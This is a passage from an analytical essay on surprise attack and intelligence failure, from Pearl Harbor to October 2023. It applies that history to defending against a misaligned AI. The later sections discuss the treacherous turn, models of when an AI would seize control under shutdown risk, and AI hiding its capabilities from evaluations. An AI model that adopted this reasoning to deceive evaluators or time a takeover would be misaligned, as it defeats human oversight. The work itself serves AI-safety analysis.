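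Wirtz claims that those who rely on surprise may win a battle but "rarely achieve overall victory in war." He gives examples but doesn't count how often this happens. Japan fits the pattern: it won at Pearl Harbor and lost the war. Egypt in 1973 fits less well. It did not win the fighting, but it got the negotiations Sadat wanted and recovered Sinai under a peace treaty signed in 1979. Even when the attacker eventually loses, the defender may be unable to repair the harm done in the first few hours.

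### Other reasons for disbelief

*Bringing Politics Back In* explains the surprise by Israeli politics rather than by the boldness of Hamas's plan. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's coalition cared most about the West Bank, and a quiet Hamas suited the coalition because the division between Hamas and the Palestinian Authority made a Palestinian state less likely. Ministers therefore had no incentive to question intelligence officers who told them that Hamas did not want a war. In the summer of 2023, the leaders of two intelligence agencies warned that Israel's enemies saw its domestic quarrels as weakness and might attack. Netanyahu discounted the warning, which was inconvenient for his program. The army later concluded that Hamas's decision to attack had nothing to do with the protests in Israel, so the agencies may have correctly seen the danger but misjudged its cause.

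This account helps explain why nobody above the intelligence officers challenged them. It explains less about why the officers who read Jericho Wall dismissed it, since they did so before that coalition took office in December 2022. According to Ynetnews, Netanyahu heard about the 2018 version of the plan, but there is no sign that the detailed version reached him.

Uri Bar-Joseph, a historian of the 1973 war, stresses conformity. He told Milshtein that in 1973 many people in the military intelligence directorate warned of the danger and their chief ignored them, whereas in 2023 most of the directorate was wrong. Shortly before the attack, the army set up red teams to question the belief that Hamas was deterred. The teams reported at the end of September and largely agreed that it was. The risk paradox may help explain this uniformity. If a plan looks absurd to any well-informed officer,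 asking a second group of them will not help much.

### Stronger attackers and plans that never happen

Handel wrote that the strong lack an incentive to use surprise. Wirtz admits that this goes too far, because stronger sides often want surprise too. He claims only that weaker sides are more likely to attempt operations that would fail without it. In September 2024, Israel, the stronger side, blew up pagers and walkie-talkies carried by members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, and soon afterward killed its leader. Jones and Pinfold describe Hezbollah as crippled, and Israel did not lose afterward. The attack is still consistent with Wirtz's narrower claim, since Israel had other ways to fight Hezbollah.

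Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in June 1941 is a harder case for the claim that surprise attackers are usually weaker and usually lose. Germany had already conquered much of Europe, and it staked a great deal on a quick victory. The historian Victor Davis Hanson, in a 2017 interview for the Hoover Institution, argues that the Germans overestimated their own strength and underestimated their enemies'. They did not attack out of a sense of weakness. Calling Germany the weaker side because it lost would make the claim about surprise attackers true by definition. This exception matters for any defender whose adversary may be the stronger one, as a misaligned AI might be.

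Wirtz also developed the theory by looking back at attacks that happened. To know how often a defender should believe a far-fetched plan, we would also need to count the ones that nobody carried out. In an endnote, Wirtz mentions one of these, a Hezbollah plan to invade northern Israel from which Jericho Wall was apparently adapted. Hezbollah had rehearsed it every year for more than a decade without attempting it, so an Israeli analyst who called it aspirational would have been right each year.

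## Deception and the choice of when to strike

An enemy that rehearses for years without attacking, as Hezbollah did, may be waiting for an important enough occasion, though a defender watching it may conclude that it doesn't intend to attack. In *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979), the American political scientist Robert Axelrod worked out when waiting is rational.

### Saving a surprise for high stakes

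Axelrod's article is about resources for surprise, such as a double agent, a cracked code, a new weapon or a sudden change in routine. Using such a resource usually risks exposing it. For example, the British used double agents to mislead Hitler about where the Allies would land on D-Day. If those agents had told an equally large lie about something minor a year earlier, the Germans might not have believed them in 1944.

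Some writers have claimed that the British let German bombers destroy much of Coventry in 1940 rather than reveal that they were reading German codes. Axelrod notes that the historians Michael Howard and David Kahn dispute this.

Under Axelrod's assumptions, the best policy is to hold the resource back until the stakes reach a certain threshold, then use it. He illustrates this with rolls of a die, and the following game produces his figures. Each round, the player rolls a die, and the number is the stake in dollars. A player who holds back loses the stake and rolls again. A player who uses the resource wins twice the stake, and the game ends.

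| Use the resource on a roll of | Average result |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | $7.00 |
| 2 or more | $7.80 |
| 3 or more | $8.25 |
| 4 or more | $8.00 |
| 5 or more | $6.00 |
| 6 only | −$3.00 |

A player who waits for a three or more wins $9 on average, after losing an average of 75 cents while waiting. A player who waits for a six wins $12, but first goes through an average of five losing rounds at $3 each. Waiting for a moderately high roll is therefore better than not waiting at all, but waiting for a six is worse. Axelrod's calculation leaves out the player's dislike of risk and the possibility of running out of money before a good roll comes.

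Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapted the model to flaws in computer systems that an attacker knows about and the target does not. In this version, holding back costs nothing directly, but the target may fix the flaw in the meantime. *Persistence*, *P*, is the chance that the resource will still work next year if the attacker leaves it alone. *Stealth*, *S*, is the chance that it will still work next year if the attacker uses it now. The value of the resource is:

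*V* = *qG* / [1 − *wP* + *qw*(*P* − *S*)]

Here *q* is the chance that this year's stakes reach the attacker's threshold, *G* is the average gain when they do, and *w* is the value today of one unit gained next year. Suppose the stakes are again the roll of a die, *w* is 0.9, and using the resource halves its chance of surviving. If the resource is certain to last when unused, the attacker should wait for a roll of four or more, which makes the resource worth 7.69. If it has a 10% chance of lasting when unused, the attacker should use it immediately, whatever the stakes.

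Waiting is more worthwhile when the stakes are occasionally very large. If the six possible stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 instead of 1 to 6, the holder of the lasting resource should wait to use it until the stakes are 16 or 32.

Axelrod and Iliev apply the model to real cases such as Stuxnet, the computer worm that disabled about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. Stuxnet relied on four undiscovered software flaws. Someone could have found and fixed any of them, so the attackers had reason to hurry. They designed the worm to be hard to notice, and it escaped detection for 17 months.

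China's control of 97% of the world's rare-earth exports, by contrast, would probably have lasted for years. In September 2010, China cut off those exports during a dispute over a fishing captain Japan had detained. Japan released him within three days, but importing countries then invested in other suppliers. Axelrod and Iliev think China should have waited for a more important dispute.

### What good behavior at low stakes proves

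A patient attacker behaves well until the stakes are high, so its earlier conduct is weak evidence of what it will do then. Suppose an intelligence service thinks there is a 10% chance that one of its sources is secretly working for the enemy. The source sends 100 accurate reports on minor matters. If a disloyal source would lie in 5% of such reports, this record reduces the chance of disloyalty to less than 0.1%. But if a disloyal source would save its lies for something important, it would be as likely as a loyal one to produce this record, and the chance is still 10%.

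Axelrod warned that leaders may become overconfident about predicting their opponents just when the stakes get large, because their predictions have done well on ordinary occasions, when the opponent had no reason to use up a means of surprise. He and Iliev make the same point about computer security, where it is a mistake to judge one's vulnerability by the attacks that come when little is at stake.

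Axelrod also suggested that better technology for observing an opponent may create more opportunities for deception. An observer who can see more tends to rely on what it sees, and the opponent can stage some of it. In August 1943, eight British Mosquito bombers flew toward Berlin along a route that Mosquitoes had often taken before. The Germans took them for the vanguard of another attack on the city, while the main British force bombed the rocket research center at Peenemünde. The deception worked only because the Germans could track the Mosquitoes. Egypt's repeated exercises in 1973 similarly misled Israel because Israeli analysts were watching them.

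### Keeping each stake low

Defenders can sometimes influence the stakes. Axelrod observes that negotiators can divide an agreement into stages of roughly equal importance, so that no stage gives either side enough reason to betray the other. He gives staged troop withdrawals and some arms-control agreements as examples.

Suppose a country would lose 15 units of future benefit by breaking an agreement. If it could gain 100 units by cheating on a single large withdrawal, it should cheat. If the agreement divides the withdrawal into ten steps, and cheating on any one step gains only 10 units, it should comply at every step. Dividing the withdrawal works only if the country has future benefits to lose. Axelrod and Iliev found that when the stakes never vary, an attacker with no relationship to protect should use its resource at once and keep using it. Even then, the defender learns of the danger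 early, with little harm done.

A related idea is to begin with small stakes and raise them as trust grows. In *Building Rational Cooperation On Their Own*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2018) studied a game in which two people choose twice whether to cooperate or betray each other, and decide how to split the total stake between the rounds. They argue that a smaller first round can encourage cooperation, because some people will cooperate if they think their partner is likely enough to do the same. They add that the second round should not be too much larger than the first. A patient deceiver would cooperate in a small first round and betray its partner in a very large second one.

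### Why a strong attacker may look weak

An attacker may also hide how strong it is. This is more puzzling, because a government that can show it would win a war should get better terms without fighting. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev, 2010) starts from China's entry into the Korean War.

In the fall of 1950, American-led United Nations forces were advancing through North Korea. China wanted to stop them but made only vague threats. Its troops entered Korea in secret over mountain roads, and any soldier who had to march by day had orders to stand still if a plane appeared. In late November, American commanders estimated that no more than about 70,000 Chinese troops faced 440,000 UN troops. The actual number of Chinese troops was over 300,000. General Douglas MacArthur began an offensive on November 24, and the Chinese shattered it. By keeping its force secret, China gained a great advantage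 in battle but gave up the chance to deter the Americans from advancing.

In Slantchev's model, a challenger demands a share of some prize, and an opponent who doesn't know the challenger's strength either accepts or goes to war. Before fighting, the opponent can pay to prepare. Suppose the prize is worth 100 units, war costs each side 5 and preparing costs 10. Preparation reduces a strong challenger's chance of winning from 90% to 60%, and a weak one's from 20% to 15%. It therefore saves the opponent 30 units on average against a strong challenger but only 5 against a weak one. If *q* is the probability that the challenger is strong, preparing breaks even when:

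30*q* + 5(1 − *q*) = 10

The solution is 20%. A strong challenger would like to keep the opponent's suspicion at or below that level.

With these numbers, the model has an equilibrium in which a strong challenger sometimes feigns weakness. In an equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. If the challenger demands 75 units, it reveals its strength. The opponent then rejects the demand 88% of the time and fights prepared, and the challenger averages 57.4 units. If the challenger demands only 39 units, as a weak one would, the opponent accepts 60% of the time and otherwise fights unprepared. A war against an unprepared opponent is worth 85 units to the challenger, so it again averages 57.4.

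If the opponent initially thinks the challenger is equally likely to be strong or weak, the strong challenger makes the smaller demand a quarter of the time. If it did so more often, a small demand would make the opponent suspicious enough to prepare. The deception gets the challenger worse terms, because it receives only 39 units whenever the opponent accepts.

Slantchev concludes that an opponent's failure to show strength does not prove weakness. Defenders also have a reason in his model to lower the cost of preparing, because feints are more common when that cost is higher. In the example, if preparing cost 15 units instead of 10, the strong challenger would feign weakness about two-thirds of the time. Feints become rarer when an unprepared defender has more to lose, because the defender then prepares on less suspicion. If the strong challenger's chance of beating an unprepared defender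 rose from 90% to 95%, the challenger would feign weakness only 20% of the time.

The model may not fully explain China's behavior. Slantchev acknowledges that by the time Mao Zedong decided to intervene, China may no longer have been able to deter the Americans without open Soviet support. If so, China gave up little chance of deterrence by keeping its intervention secret.

### The treacherous turn

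The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a similar danger from AI in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In his scenario, reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, years of experience show that smarter AI systems have fewer accidents. Developers conclude that intelligence makes AI safer, and careful tests of a powerful new system seem to confirm it. But the system has been cooperating only because it is weak, and it strikes once it is strong enough. Bostrom called this the *treacherous turn*.

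Axelrod's attacker waits for an important occasion, whereas Bostrom's AI waits to grow stronger. This difference affects whether waiting is worthwhile at all. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI that earns a reward in each period until people shut it down. The AI can instead seize control, which always succeeds. Its position does not improve with time, so it should seize control either immediately or never. If it values each period's reward 1% less than the last and faces a 1% risk of shutdown per period, cooperating is worth about 50 periods of reward and taking control is worth 99, minus whatever it loses in the takeover.

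The result changes if takeovers can fail. Suppose the only downside of an attempt is that the AI is shut down if it fails. The AI in this example would then prefer an attempt to permanent cooperation only if its chance of success were above 51%. If it expected its chances to improve, it could do better still by waiting, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. A 10% risk of shutdown per period would reduce the required chance of success to about 9%. Frequent shutdowns could therefore provoke more attempts, but they would also make the AI act while it was still likely to fail.

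A strong AI may also have reason to look weak. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, considers people who would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. If highly capable systems are not too common and the burden of hiding their ability is small enough, all of them hide it, including those that share human aims. Suppose an AI values continuing to run at 100 units, and an evaluation has a 30% chance of catching the deception. Hiding then benefits the AI if the burden is less than 70 units. Mohseni concludes that a decision to halt AI should not depend on capability alone, since such a rule would make the evaluations uninformative.

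The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) that dangerous misjudgments are especially likely because AI capabilities are hard to measure. Smarter systems may not solve this problem. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that such failures come from incentives to keep information private, which greater ability does not remove.

### Where an AI system may differ

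Axelrod and Slantchev assume an attacker with fixed goals that weighs the likely results of each choice. A treacherous turn also requires an AI to care about the distant future. In Saklakov's model, an AI that values each period half as much as the one before would not seize control even if it would lose nothing by doing so. An AI system that wants only to finish its current task also has little reason to save a betrayal for later.

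An AI may also misjudge its chances of success. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) models an agent that understands the reward for deception and the penalty for failure but is wrong about the risk. Such an agent may deceive people when a better-informed one would not. Defenders might therefore see clumsy attempts at deception when little is at stake, but they could not count on every dangerous system to make them.

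Developers also replace and retrain AI systems often. In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, a system that expects to lose its present aims at the next update has low persistence and should act early. But Bostrom notes that an AI may not mind being shut down if it expects its successor to have similar goals. It might even malfunction in a way that reassures the engineers, so that they trust the next system more. He also describes a treacherous turn without any earlier deceit. An AI told to make its sponsor happy does so by being helpful, until it becomes clever enough to think of putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain. Until then, it would have no hostile plan to discover.

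In Slantchev's model, a strong challenger that feigns weakness gives up better terms. An AI that makes no demands would have no terms to lose, but feigning weakness might still get it discarded, since developers tend to discard systems that perform badly. Hiding only its most dangerous abilities would reduce that risk. An AI that could tell a test from a real opportunity would also find it easier to behave well until the stakes were high.

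Axelrod also assumes that the attacker cannot influence the stakes. An AI might raise them by earning trust and wider access, but the people who grant the access can limit what any one system could gain by betraying them. Those limits have to apply to all of a system's copies together. If a thousand copies each control something minor and can act at once, the stakes are the sum of everything they control.

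## Whether better organization can prevent surprise

After a surprise attack, governments usually investigate and then reorganize their intelligence services. Scholars have argued for half a century about whether this helps much. Some think surprise comes mainly from limits of human judgment that no reorganization can remove, while others think badly organized agencies miss attacks that better organized ones would catch.

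### Why Betts thinks failure is inevitable

Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision: Why Intelligence Failures Are Inevitable* (1978) that three obstacles persist however intelligence is organized. Evidence about an enemy's plans is ambiguous. Analysts therefore hedge, and leaders can then find support in the analysts' reports for whatever they already wanted to do. Reforms also fade. *Are Intelligence Failures Inevitable?* (Trujillo, 2012) explains that new procedures take time, effort and money, so they wear away unless the officials who read intelligence get some practical benefit from them.

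Betts concluded, in a passage quoted in Kitchens's *Crisis and Intelligence*, that intelligence failure is "political and psychological more often than organizational." Two failures less than a year apart show why a general cure is hard to find. In October 1973, officials disregarded signs of war because analysts had judged war unlikely in their finished reports. In the Cyprus crisis of 1974, American decision-makers paid too much attention to the latest raw reports and too little to finished ones. Requiring leaders to read more raw reports would have helped in 1973 but done harm in 1974.

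Even if surprise is inevitable in the long run, better organization could make it less frequent. Suppose an intelligence service gives usable warning of 95% of attacks. Over 20 independent attempts, it has a 64% chance of missing at least one. If reforms raise its success rate to 99%, that chance falls to 18%. The service would still miss an attack eventually, but the reforms would have prevented a great deal of harm. Betts himself expects reform to bring some improvement, but only at the margins, according to Dujmovic's (2007) review of Betts's book *Enemies of Intelligence*.

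### The usual remedies

Betts considered six common remedies and judged each either impractical or likely to create a new problem. The simplest is worst-case analysis, which treats every threat as serious. Trujillo points out that this is expensive and makes officials less sensitive to real threats. It can also provoke an enemy. Ikani notes that Israeli leaders hesitated to mobilize in 1973 partly because doing so might have encouraged Egypt and Syria to prepare for war.

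Under multiple advocacy, agencies with different views debate them in front of leaders. Betts objects that leaders who are not experts struggle to judge between experts who disagree. Giving every side equal resources strengthens the wrong arguments along with the right ones. Before the Tet Offensive, three intelligence agencies in Washington put Communist strength in South Vietnam at about 600,000, while the American embassy and military command in Saigon put it at 300,000. Kitchens writes that the two sides never settled the matter, which contributed to the misjudgment of what the Communists could do. In 1978, American agencies disagreed about whether the Shah of Iran's power rested on his army or on popular support, and they never finished their joint estimate.

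A devil's advocate argues against the prevailing view, whether or not he believes his own argument. American intelligence considered creating a post for one after failing to foresee the Yom Kippur War. On the day of the attack, the CIA wrote in its bulletin that war made little sense for Egypt and would be "suicidal" for Syria's president. William Colby, who had been the agency's director for only a month, wanted an automatic challenge to any consensus. In *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*, Marchio (2023) uses the files to trace the idea's history.

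Colby's staff took about a year to produce a study, and most of the managers they interviewed disliked the plan. Some said that people playing a role drift toward extreme positions, and that everyone discounts what they say because it is a role. One senior officer asked what policymakers were supposed to do with an opposing view that the agencies had no reason to believe. The staff observed that managers were generally most willing to accept the versions of the plan least likely to have a real effect. Colby received a compromise proposal in February 1975, and Marchio found no record that Colby acted on it.

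The agencies tried a stronger challenge in 1976, when three teams of outsiders competed with government analysts in assessing the Soviet Union. The teams on air defense and missile accuracy worked constructively. The team on Soviet objectives wrote a long polemic against the analysts, and someone leaked it. Three exercises can't prove much, but they suggest that challenges are more useful on narrow questions with technical answers. Betts later supported a modest version, in which a generalist known for exceptional thinking would argue in every major estimate that a sharp change might be coming.

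Consolidation, or merging agencies, removes duplication but also removes competition. Trujillo adds that the old rivalries tend to come back.

Incentives for analysts are just as hard to get right. Betts retells a story about a researcher who retired from the British Foreign Office in 1950 after 47 years. Every year worried colleagues told him war was coming, and every year he denied it. "I was only wrong twice," he said. A ministry that rewarded accurate forecasts would have rated him highly even though he missed both world wars, while one that punished analysts for missing wars would have encouraged him to predict war every year.

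The last remedy is to train people to recognize their own biases. Betts objected that "cognition cannot be altered by legislation," but a 2004 law required American analysts to use structured techniques, such as listing rival hypotheses and checking the evidence against each, according to *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* reports that researchers have rarely tested these techniques rigorously. Critics also warn that analysts may overcorrect from too much confidence to too little. Training analysts does nothing to correct the biases of leaders, who have even less time. Even as a junior member of the National Security Council staff, a job he held briefly, Betts never managed to read all the relevant analyses.

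### Agencies that did not adapt

In *Spying Blind* (2007), the political scientist Amy Zegart argues that the United States was vulnerable on September 11 chiefly because its intelligence agencies had failed to adapt to the end of the Cold War. She found a dozen major unclassified studies of intelligence and counterterrorism from the ten years before the attacks. They made more than 500 recommendations, 340 of which concerned the intelligence agencies. The agencies fully carried out 35 of these and took no action on 268.

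The 35 successes were less impressive than they look, because most of them called for further study of a problem. Zegart reported this in a blog post, *9/11* (2007). Accused of judging the agencies with hindsight, she replied that her evidence came from documents written before the attacks. Of the 340 recommendations, 84% dealt with four problems that official investigators also identified after the attacks: sharing information, working as a team, setting priorities and recruiting human sources.

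Zegart attributes the failure to agency cultures that resisted new tasks and technologies, promotion systems that rewarded the wrong work, and the lack of anyone with the power to make the agencies act together. The FBI declared terrorism its first priority in 1998, but three years later only 6% of its staff worked on it, and new agents got more vacation time than counterterrorism training. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center had five analysts assigned to bin Laden. Across the government, 46 agencies worked on counterterrorism without a common strategy or budget.

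This is good evidence that the agencies knew about their faults and didn't fix them, but it doesn't show that fixing them would have stopped the attacks. Zegart says no one will ever know whether it would have. Joshua Rovner and Austin Long criticized her argument and debated it with her in *How Intelligent Is Intelligence Reform?* (2006). Betts thinks the main intelligence failure before September 11 was that the agencies had collected too little unambiguous information.

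Zegart and Betts agree more than the titles of their works suggest. She quotes his remark that "even the best intelligence systems will have big failures" and answers that the American system was nowhere near the best. But her count of ignored recommendations also supports his pessimism about reform. The government ignored 268 of them in ten years, while its own officials were warning of terrorism, and it will probably ignore many future ones too.

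### What a study of failures cannot show

Zegart first planned to compare agencies that adapted well with those that adapted badly. She dropped the plan because every official she asked said that none had adapted particularly well. Most research on surprise also lacks such comparisons, because scholars have mainly studied single failures.

Historians cannot tell whether mistaken assumptions explain why some defenders failed by studying only the failures. They also need to know how often leaders who stopped attacks held such assumptions. Suppose the victim's leaders held a mistaken assumption in 18 of 20 successful surprise attacks, and the defenders' leaders held one in 72 of 80 attacks that were stopped in the same period. The proportion is 90% in both groups, so mistaken assumptions would not explain why some defenders failed.

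Intelligence successes are hard to study because they attract little attention, often stay classified, and sometimes look like mistakes. Betts cites the historian Avi Shlaim, who describes analysts predicting an attack that the enemy then calls off because it has lost the advantage of surprise. The prediction appears false, and the analysts lose credibility.

This selection bias makes warning look less reliable than it is. It only slightly weakens Betts's main claim, which requires only that some failures will continue. It matters more for judging which reforms work, because a feature common to the famous failures may be just as common among attacks that defenders stopped.

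### Midway and the study of success

In his 1987 book *Intelligence and Strategic Surprises*, the Israeli scholar Ariel Levite compared the failure of warning at Pearl Harbor with its success at the Battle of Midway. He argued that sufficiently good information can overcome the usual obstacles to warning. He and Betts debated the book in a journal in 1989.

At Midway, the Americans had the kind of warning that the commanders in Hawaii had lacked six months earlier. Edwin Layton, the Pacific Fleet's intelligence officer, forecast the Japanese attack nine days before American planes sighted the enemy carriers. Station HYPO's *The Battle of Midway* (2025) points out that this gave Admiral Chester Nimitz just enough time to make emergency repairs to the carrier *Yorktown* and assemble three carriers northeast of the island. The first estimate was that the repairs would take months. A plan that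 needed several weeks of warning would have failed even with an accurate forecast.

Wirtz (2026) argues in *Was the Battle of Midway Won or Lost?* that the American victory owed much to Japanese mistakes as well as to good intelligence. Japan sent four large carriers instead of six, although it might have made up the difference with replacement pilots or smaller carriers. The first six American air attacks did little damage. The seventh destroyed three of the four carriers while their hangars were full of bombs and torpedoes. If the seventh attack had also failed, historians might now describe Midway as an intelligence success that ended in defeat.

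Erik Dahl extended the comparison to terrorism, contrasting the September 11 attacks and the 1998 embassy bombings with a plot against New York that the authorities foiled in 1993. According to a review from Air University Press, his main conclusion is that defenders prevent attacks when they have precise tactical warning and leaders who are receptive to it. Dahl finds that in conventional wars the hardest part is persuading commanders to accept the intelligence, while with terrorism the lack of specific information matters about as much as the leaders' response.

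Jamie Sculerati, a retired Air Force colonel who reviewed the book, suggested another explanation for this difference. Commanders are used to acting on incomplete information, whereas the police need evidence that will stand up in court and may set aside anything less. If so, the difference depends partly on who receives the warning.

Dahl's explanation is useful only if we can tell whether leaders are receptive before they act. If we call Nimitz receptive because he used the warning and Kimmel unreceptive because he didn't, we have only described what happened. We do have some independent evidence that Nimitz was receptive. *Pearl Harbor and Midway* (2016), an article that stresses the influence of individuals, describes an intelligence officer persuading him that he could trust the analysis, and that kind of trust usually takes time to build.

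Even a precise warning to a receptive leader is not enough if it comes too late, as Marwan's final message did in 1973. Also, many of the foiled plots we know about were probably the work of careless plotters, so a method that stopped them may not stop a more careful enemy.

Better information doesn't always lead to better judgment, as Modern War Institute's *Surprise, Surprise* points out in discussing Israel's failure in October 2023. Levite's argument works best when the dispute is about facts, such as where a fleet is going. It works less well when the dispute is about what the enemy can achieve, as it was with Hamas's plan.

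### One warning and several audiences

The American warnings about Ukraine in 2022 are the closest thing to an experiment on whether leaders are willing to listen. US intelligence agencies described the coming invasion in what journalists later called "extraordinary detail" and said that Vladimir Putin would decide at the last minute. The Biden administration accepted their assessment, but the French and German governments remained unconvinced.

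A French insider later explained that the government in Paris did not consider American intelligence naturally reliable and thought it open to political manipulation. Ikani attributes this distrust to the mistaken claims about Iraqi weapons and to the American government's surprise when Kabul fell to the Taliban in 2021. The comparison isn't perfect, because the Americans may not have shown their allies all the evidence behind the warnings. But it supports Dahl's view that a precise warning also needs a receptive audience. It also shows another drawback of worst-case analysis, since allies may remember a false alarm for twenty years.

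Calling the Ukraine warnings a success or a failure hides this difference between Washington and Paris. Ikani grades the analysis, the communication and the leaders' response separately, on a five-point scale from complete failure to full success, and applies the scheme to three other cases.

| Case | Analysis | Communication | Leaders' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 in the United Kingdom | Significant failure | Complete failure | Significant failure |
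| Russian interference in the 2016 US election | Full success | Significant failure | Mixed |
| Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014, as seen by the European Union | Mixed | Near success | Significant failure |

In the American case, intelligence agencies had correctly identified the Russian hackers inside the Democratic National Committee's computers by 2015. That September, an FBI agent called the committee's switchboard and asked for its cybersecurity team. It had none, so the operator transferred him to the help desk. The employee he later reached was not sure he really worked for the FBI. The committee did not cooperate fully until June 2016, and WikiLeaks published 20,000 of its emails the next month. A known contact at the committee might have shortened the delay by most of a year, though better analysis would not have helped.

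Before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the European Union's consulate there reported Russian troop movements, and the foreign ministers of Poland and Sweden repeatedly warned their colleagues. Other officials dismissed the two ministers as hawks who were always worried about Russia. The annexation was also hard to predict. Just before Russia intervened, only 14% of 905 international relations scholars surveyed thought it would use force there.

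A reform that improves one of the three grades can lower another, which is close to what Betts had argued. Passing on a warning quickly leaves less time to check it, and an analyst who simplifies a finding to persuade a minister may make it less accurate.

Ikani's scheme relies on the judgment of whoever assigns the grades. All three cases used to illustrate it are surprises, so they share the selection bias of the older research and cannot show how often warnings succeed. The Ukraine warnings also suggest that the grade for leaders' response needs to specify which leaders it covers. On Ikani's scale, the same American analysis was a full success in Washington but would get a poor grade for its reception in Paris.

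### Two opposite reforms

Israel and the United States reorganized in opposite directions after their failures. Israel ended military intelligence's monopoly on the national estimate, gave the Mossad and the foreign ministry a larger part in analysis, and set up a devil's advocate office to dispute the prevailing view. These changes gave dissenters another way to reach the government, so the head of one service could no longer settle a question as completely as Zeira had.

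When there are several estimates, leaders can choose the one they like, and no service may feel fully responsible for a mistake. Betts listed six reforms that Israelis were proposing after the war, including an intelligence adviser to the prime minister and a central unit for national estimates. The United States already had an equivalent of each one, yet it had misjudged the same war. The Americans had gone wrong partly by trusting Israel's judgment, but their failure is still a fair warning against expecting too much from new offices.

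The United States had many intelligence agencies and little coordination among them, so it centralized. Following the 9/11 Commission's proposals, its 2004 reform created a director of national intelligence and a joint counterterrorism center responsible for combining what the separate agencies knew.

According to Dujmovic, Betts thinks such centers reduce competition between analysts, create new barriers to sharing information and become large, permanent bureaucracies. Betts also thinks the new director is basically the same figure as the old director of central intelligence, who could have had more power if presidents had been willing to grant it. To guard against the dangers of centralization, the 2004 law did require the new director to have red teams challenge the agencies' conclusions.

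To compare what each kind of reform gains and loses, suppose two agencies make independent mistakes, each missing 20% of attacks and raising a false alarm in 5% of quiet weeks. A government can go on alert when either agency warns (a pluralist rule) or only when both agree to warn.

| Rule | Attacks missed | Quiet weeks with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One agency decides | 20% | 5% |
| Alert if either agency warns | 4% | 9.75% |
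| Alert only if both warn | 36% | 0.25% |

Rearranging the same two agencies reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other. Reducing both requires better information or better analysis, which is why Levite's and Dahl's emphasis on good intelligence matters. Centralization can also reduce both if it brings together evidence that agencies had kept apart.

A second agency helps less if it shares the first one's assumptions. Suppose that in 10% of attacks a shared assumption misleads both agencies, and that the rest of their misses are independent. Each still misses 20% of attacks, but together they miss about 11% instead of 4%. A third agency with the same assumption lowers this only to about 10%, and more such agencies can't bring it below 10%. Israel's red teams had roughly this problem in 2023, since they largely shared the belief they were supposed to question.

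### Organizational causes that survive the dispute

Betts would call most of the following faults secondary, and Zegart would call several of them decisive. The evidence on both sides supports treating them as real causes of surprise:

- One office controls the estimate, and people who disagree with it cannot reach the leaders.
- Several agencies hold parts of the evidence, and nobody has the job of combining them.
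- Different services share an assumption, so their agreement adds little.
- Leaders announce a new priority without moving staff, money and promotions toward it.
- Officers expect to lose more from a false alarm than from keeping quiet.
- Those who give the warning and those who must act on it have not built up trust beforehand.
- Defensive plans need more notice than the intelligence service can reliably give.

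## Whether the lesson holds for an adversary smarter than its defenders

The faults that let past attackers succeed did not require those attackers to be brilliant. That is the main reason for applying the history to AI. The argument has five steps:

1. Human adversaries have repeatedly surprised competent defenders who were as intelligent as they were.
2. The main causes lay in the defenders themselves.
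3. People defending against a misaligned AI will have the same weaknesses.
4. An adversary smarter than those people will exploit the weaknesses at least as well as human attackers did, and will also have options that nobody on the defending side has conceived.
5. So defense should not depend on foreseeing the attack.

### Surprise between equals

The historical cases establish that equally capable adversaries surprise each other, but because of selection bias in the research, they don't show how often. The argument doesn't depend on the frequency, since even an excellent intelligence service will miss some attacks.

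A better objection is that the defenders were less competent than they looked. Amy Zegart found that American agencies had ignored most of the advice they received before September 11, so their failure may only show what happens to badly run organizations. This objection is weaker for Israel. Its officers had the enemy's plan of attack before both the 1973 and 2023 attacks, which is more than most services ever achieve, and they were still surprised both times.

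An attacker picks the day, place and method, while the defender has to watch everything all the time. A misaligned AI would have that advantage even if it were no smarter than a person.

### Whether the fault lay with the defenders

David Kahn, writing on Pearl Harbor, and Gary Schmitt, writing on September 11, blame missing information more than the defenders' judgment. This old dispute affects how well people can expect to defend against AI. If missing information was the main cause of surprise, people may be better placed against an AI than they were against Japan, because developers have the system on their own computers and can examine it. If disbelief was the main cause, closer examination will help much less, because people may dismiss what they find. The two Israeli cases mostly point to disbelief, Pearl Harbor mostly points to missing information, and September 11 involved a good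 deal of both.

The attackers' skill also contributed to these surprises, as when Egypt disguised its mobilization as an exercise. The more that skill mattered, the more reason there is to worry about AI, since a smarter adversary would presumably be better at deception.

### Whether AI's defenders have the same faults

AI companies have some advantages over the intelligence services of 1941 or 1973. They can study the history of strategic surprise, and OpenAI, for example, has published a framework listing the capabilities it would treat as dangerous.

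How well such a framework works depends on the people who apply it. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled the team that judged whether its models had crossed one of these thresholds. The company had just announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyberattack capabilities, its most dangerous rating, in one of its systems. However, OpenAI may have given the team's work to other staff. Bilge also writes for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence.

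An admission by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists who think people can keep AI under control, is stronger evidence. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they write that they had been "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions." They think known methods would have prevented that year's most prominent AI incident. The FAA had likewise known for years that hijackers could use short knives, but still let passengers carry them.

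Governments are slow in other ways. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), from the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, describes a deep historical reluctance to spend money on protection against threats that may never materialize. Military equipment also takes a long time to change. Construction of the first Columbia-class missile submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the navy plans to use the class until late in the century.

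All the organizational causes of past surprises apply at least partly to AI, but a smarter adversary would not make all of them worse. The last column below assumes an adversary that is trying to avoid notice.

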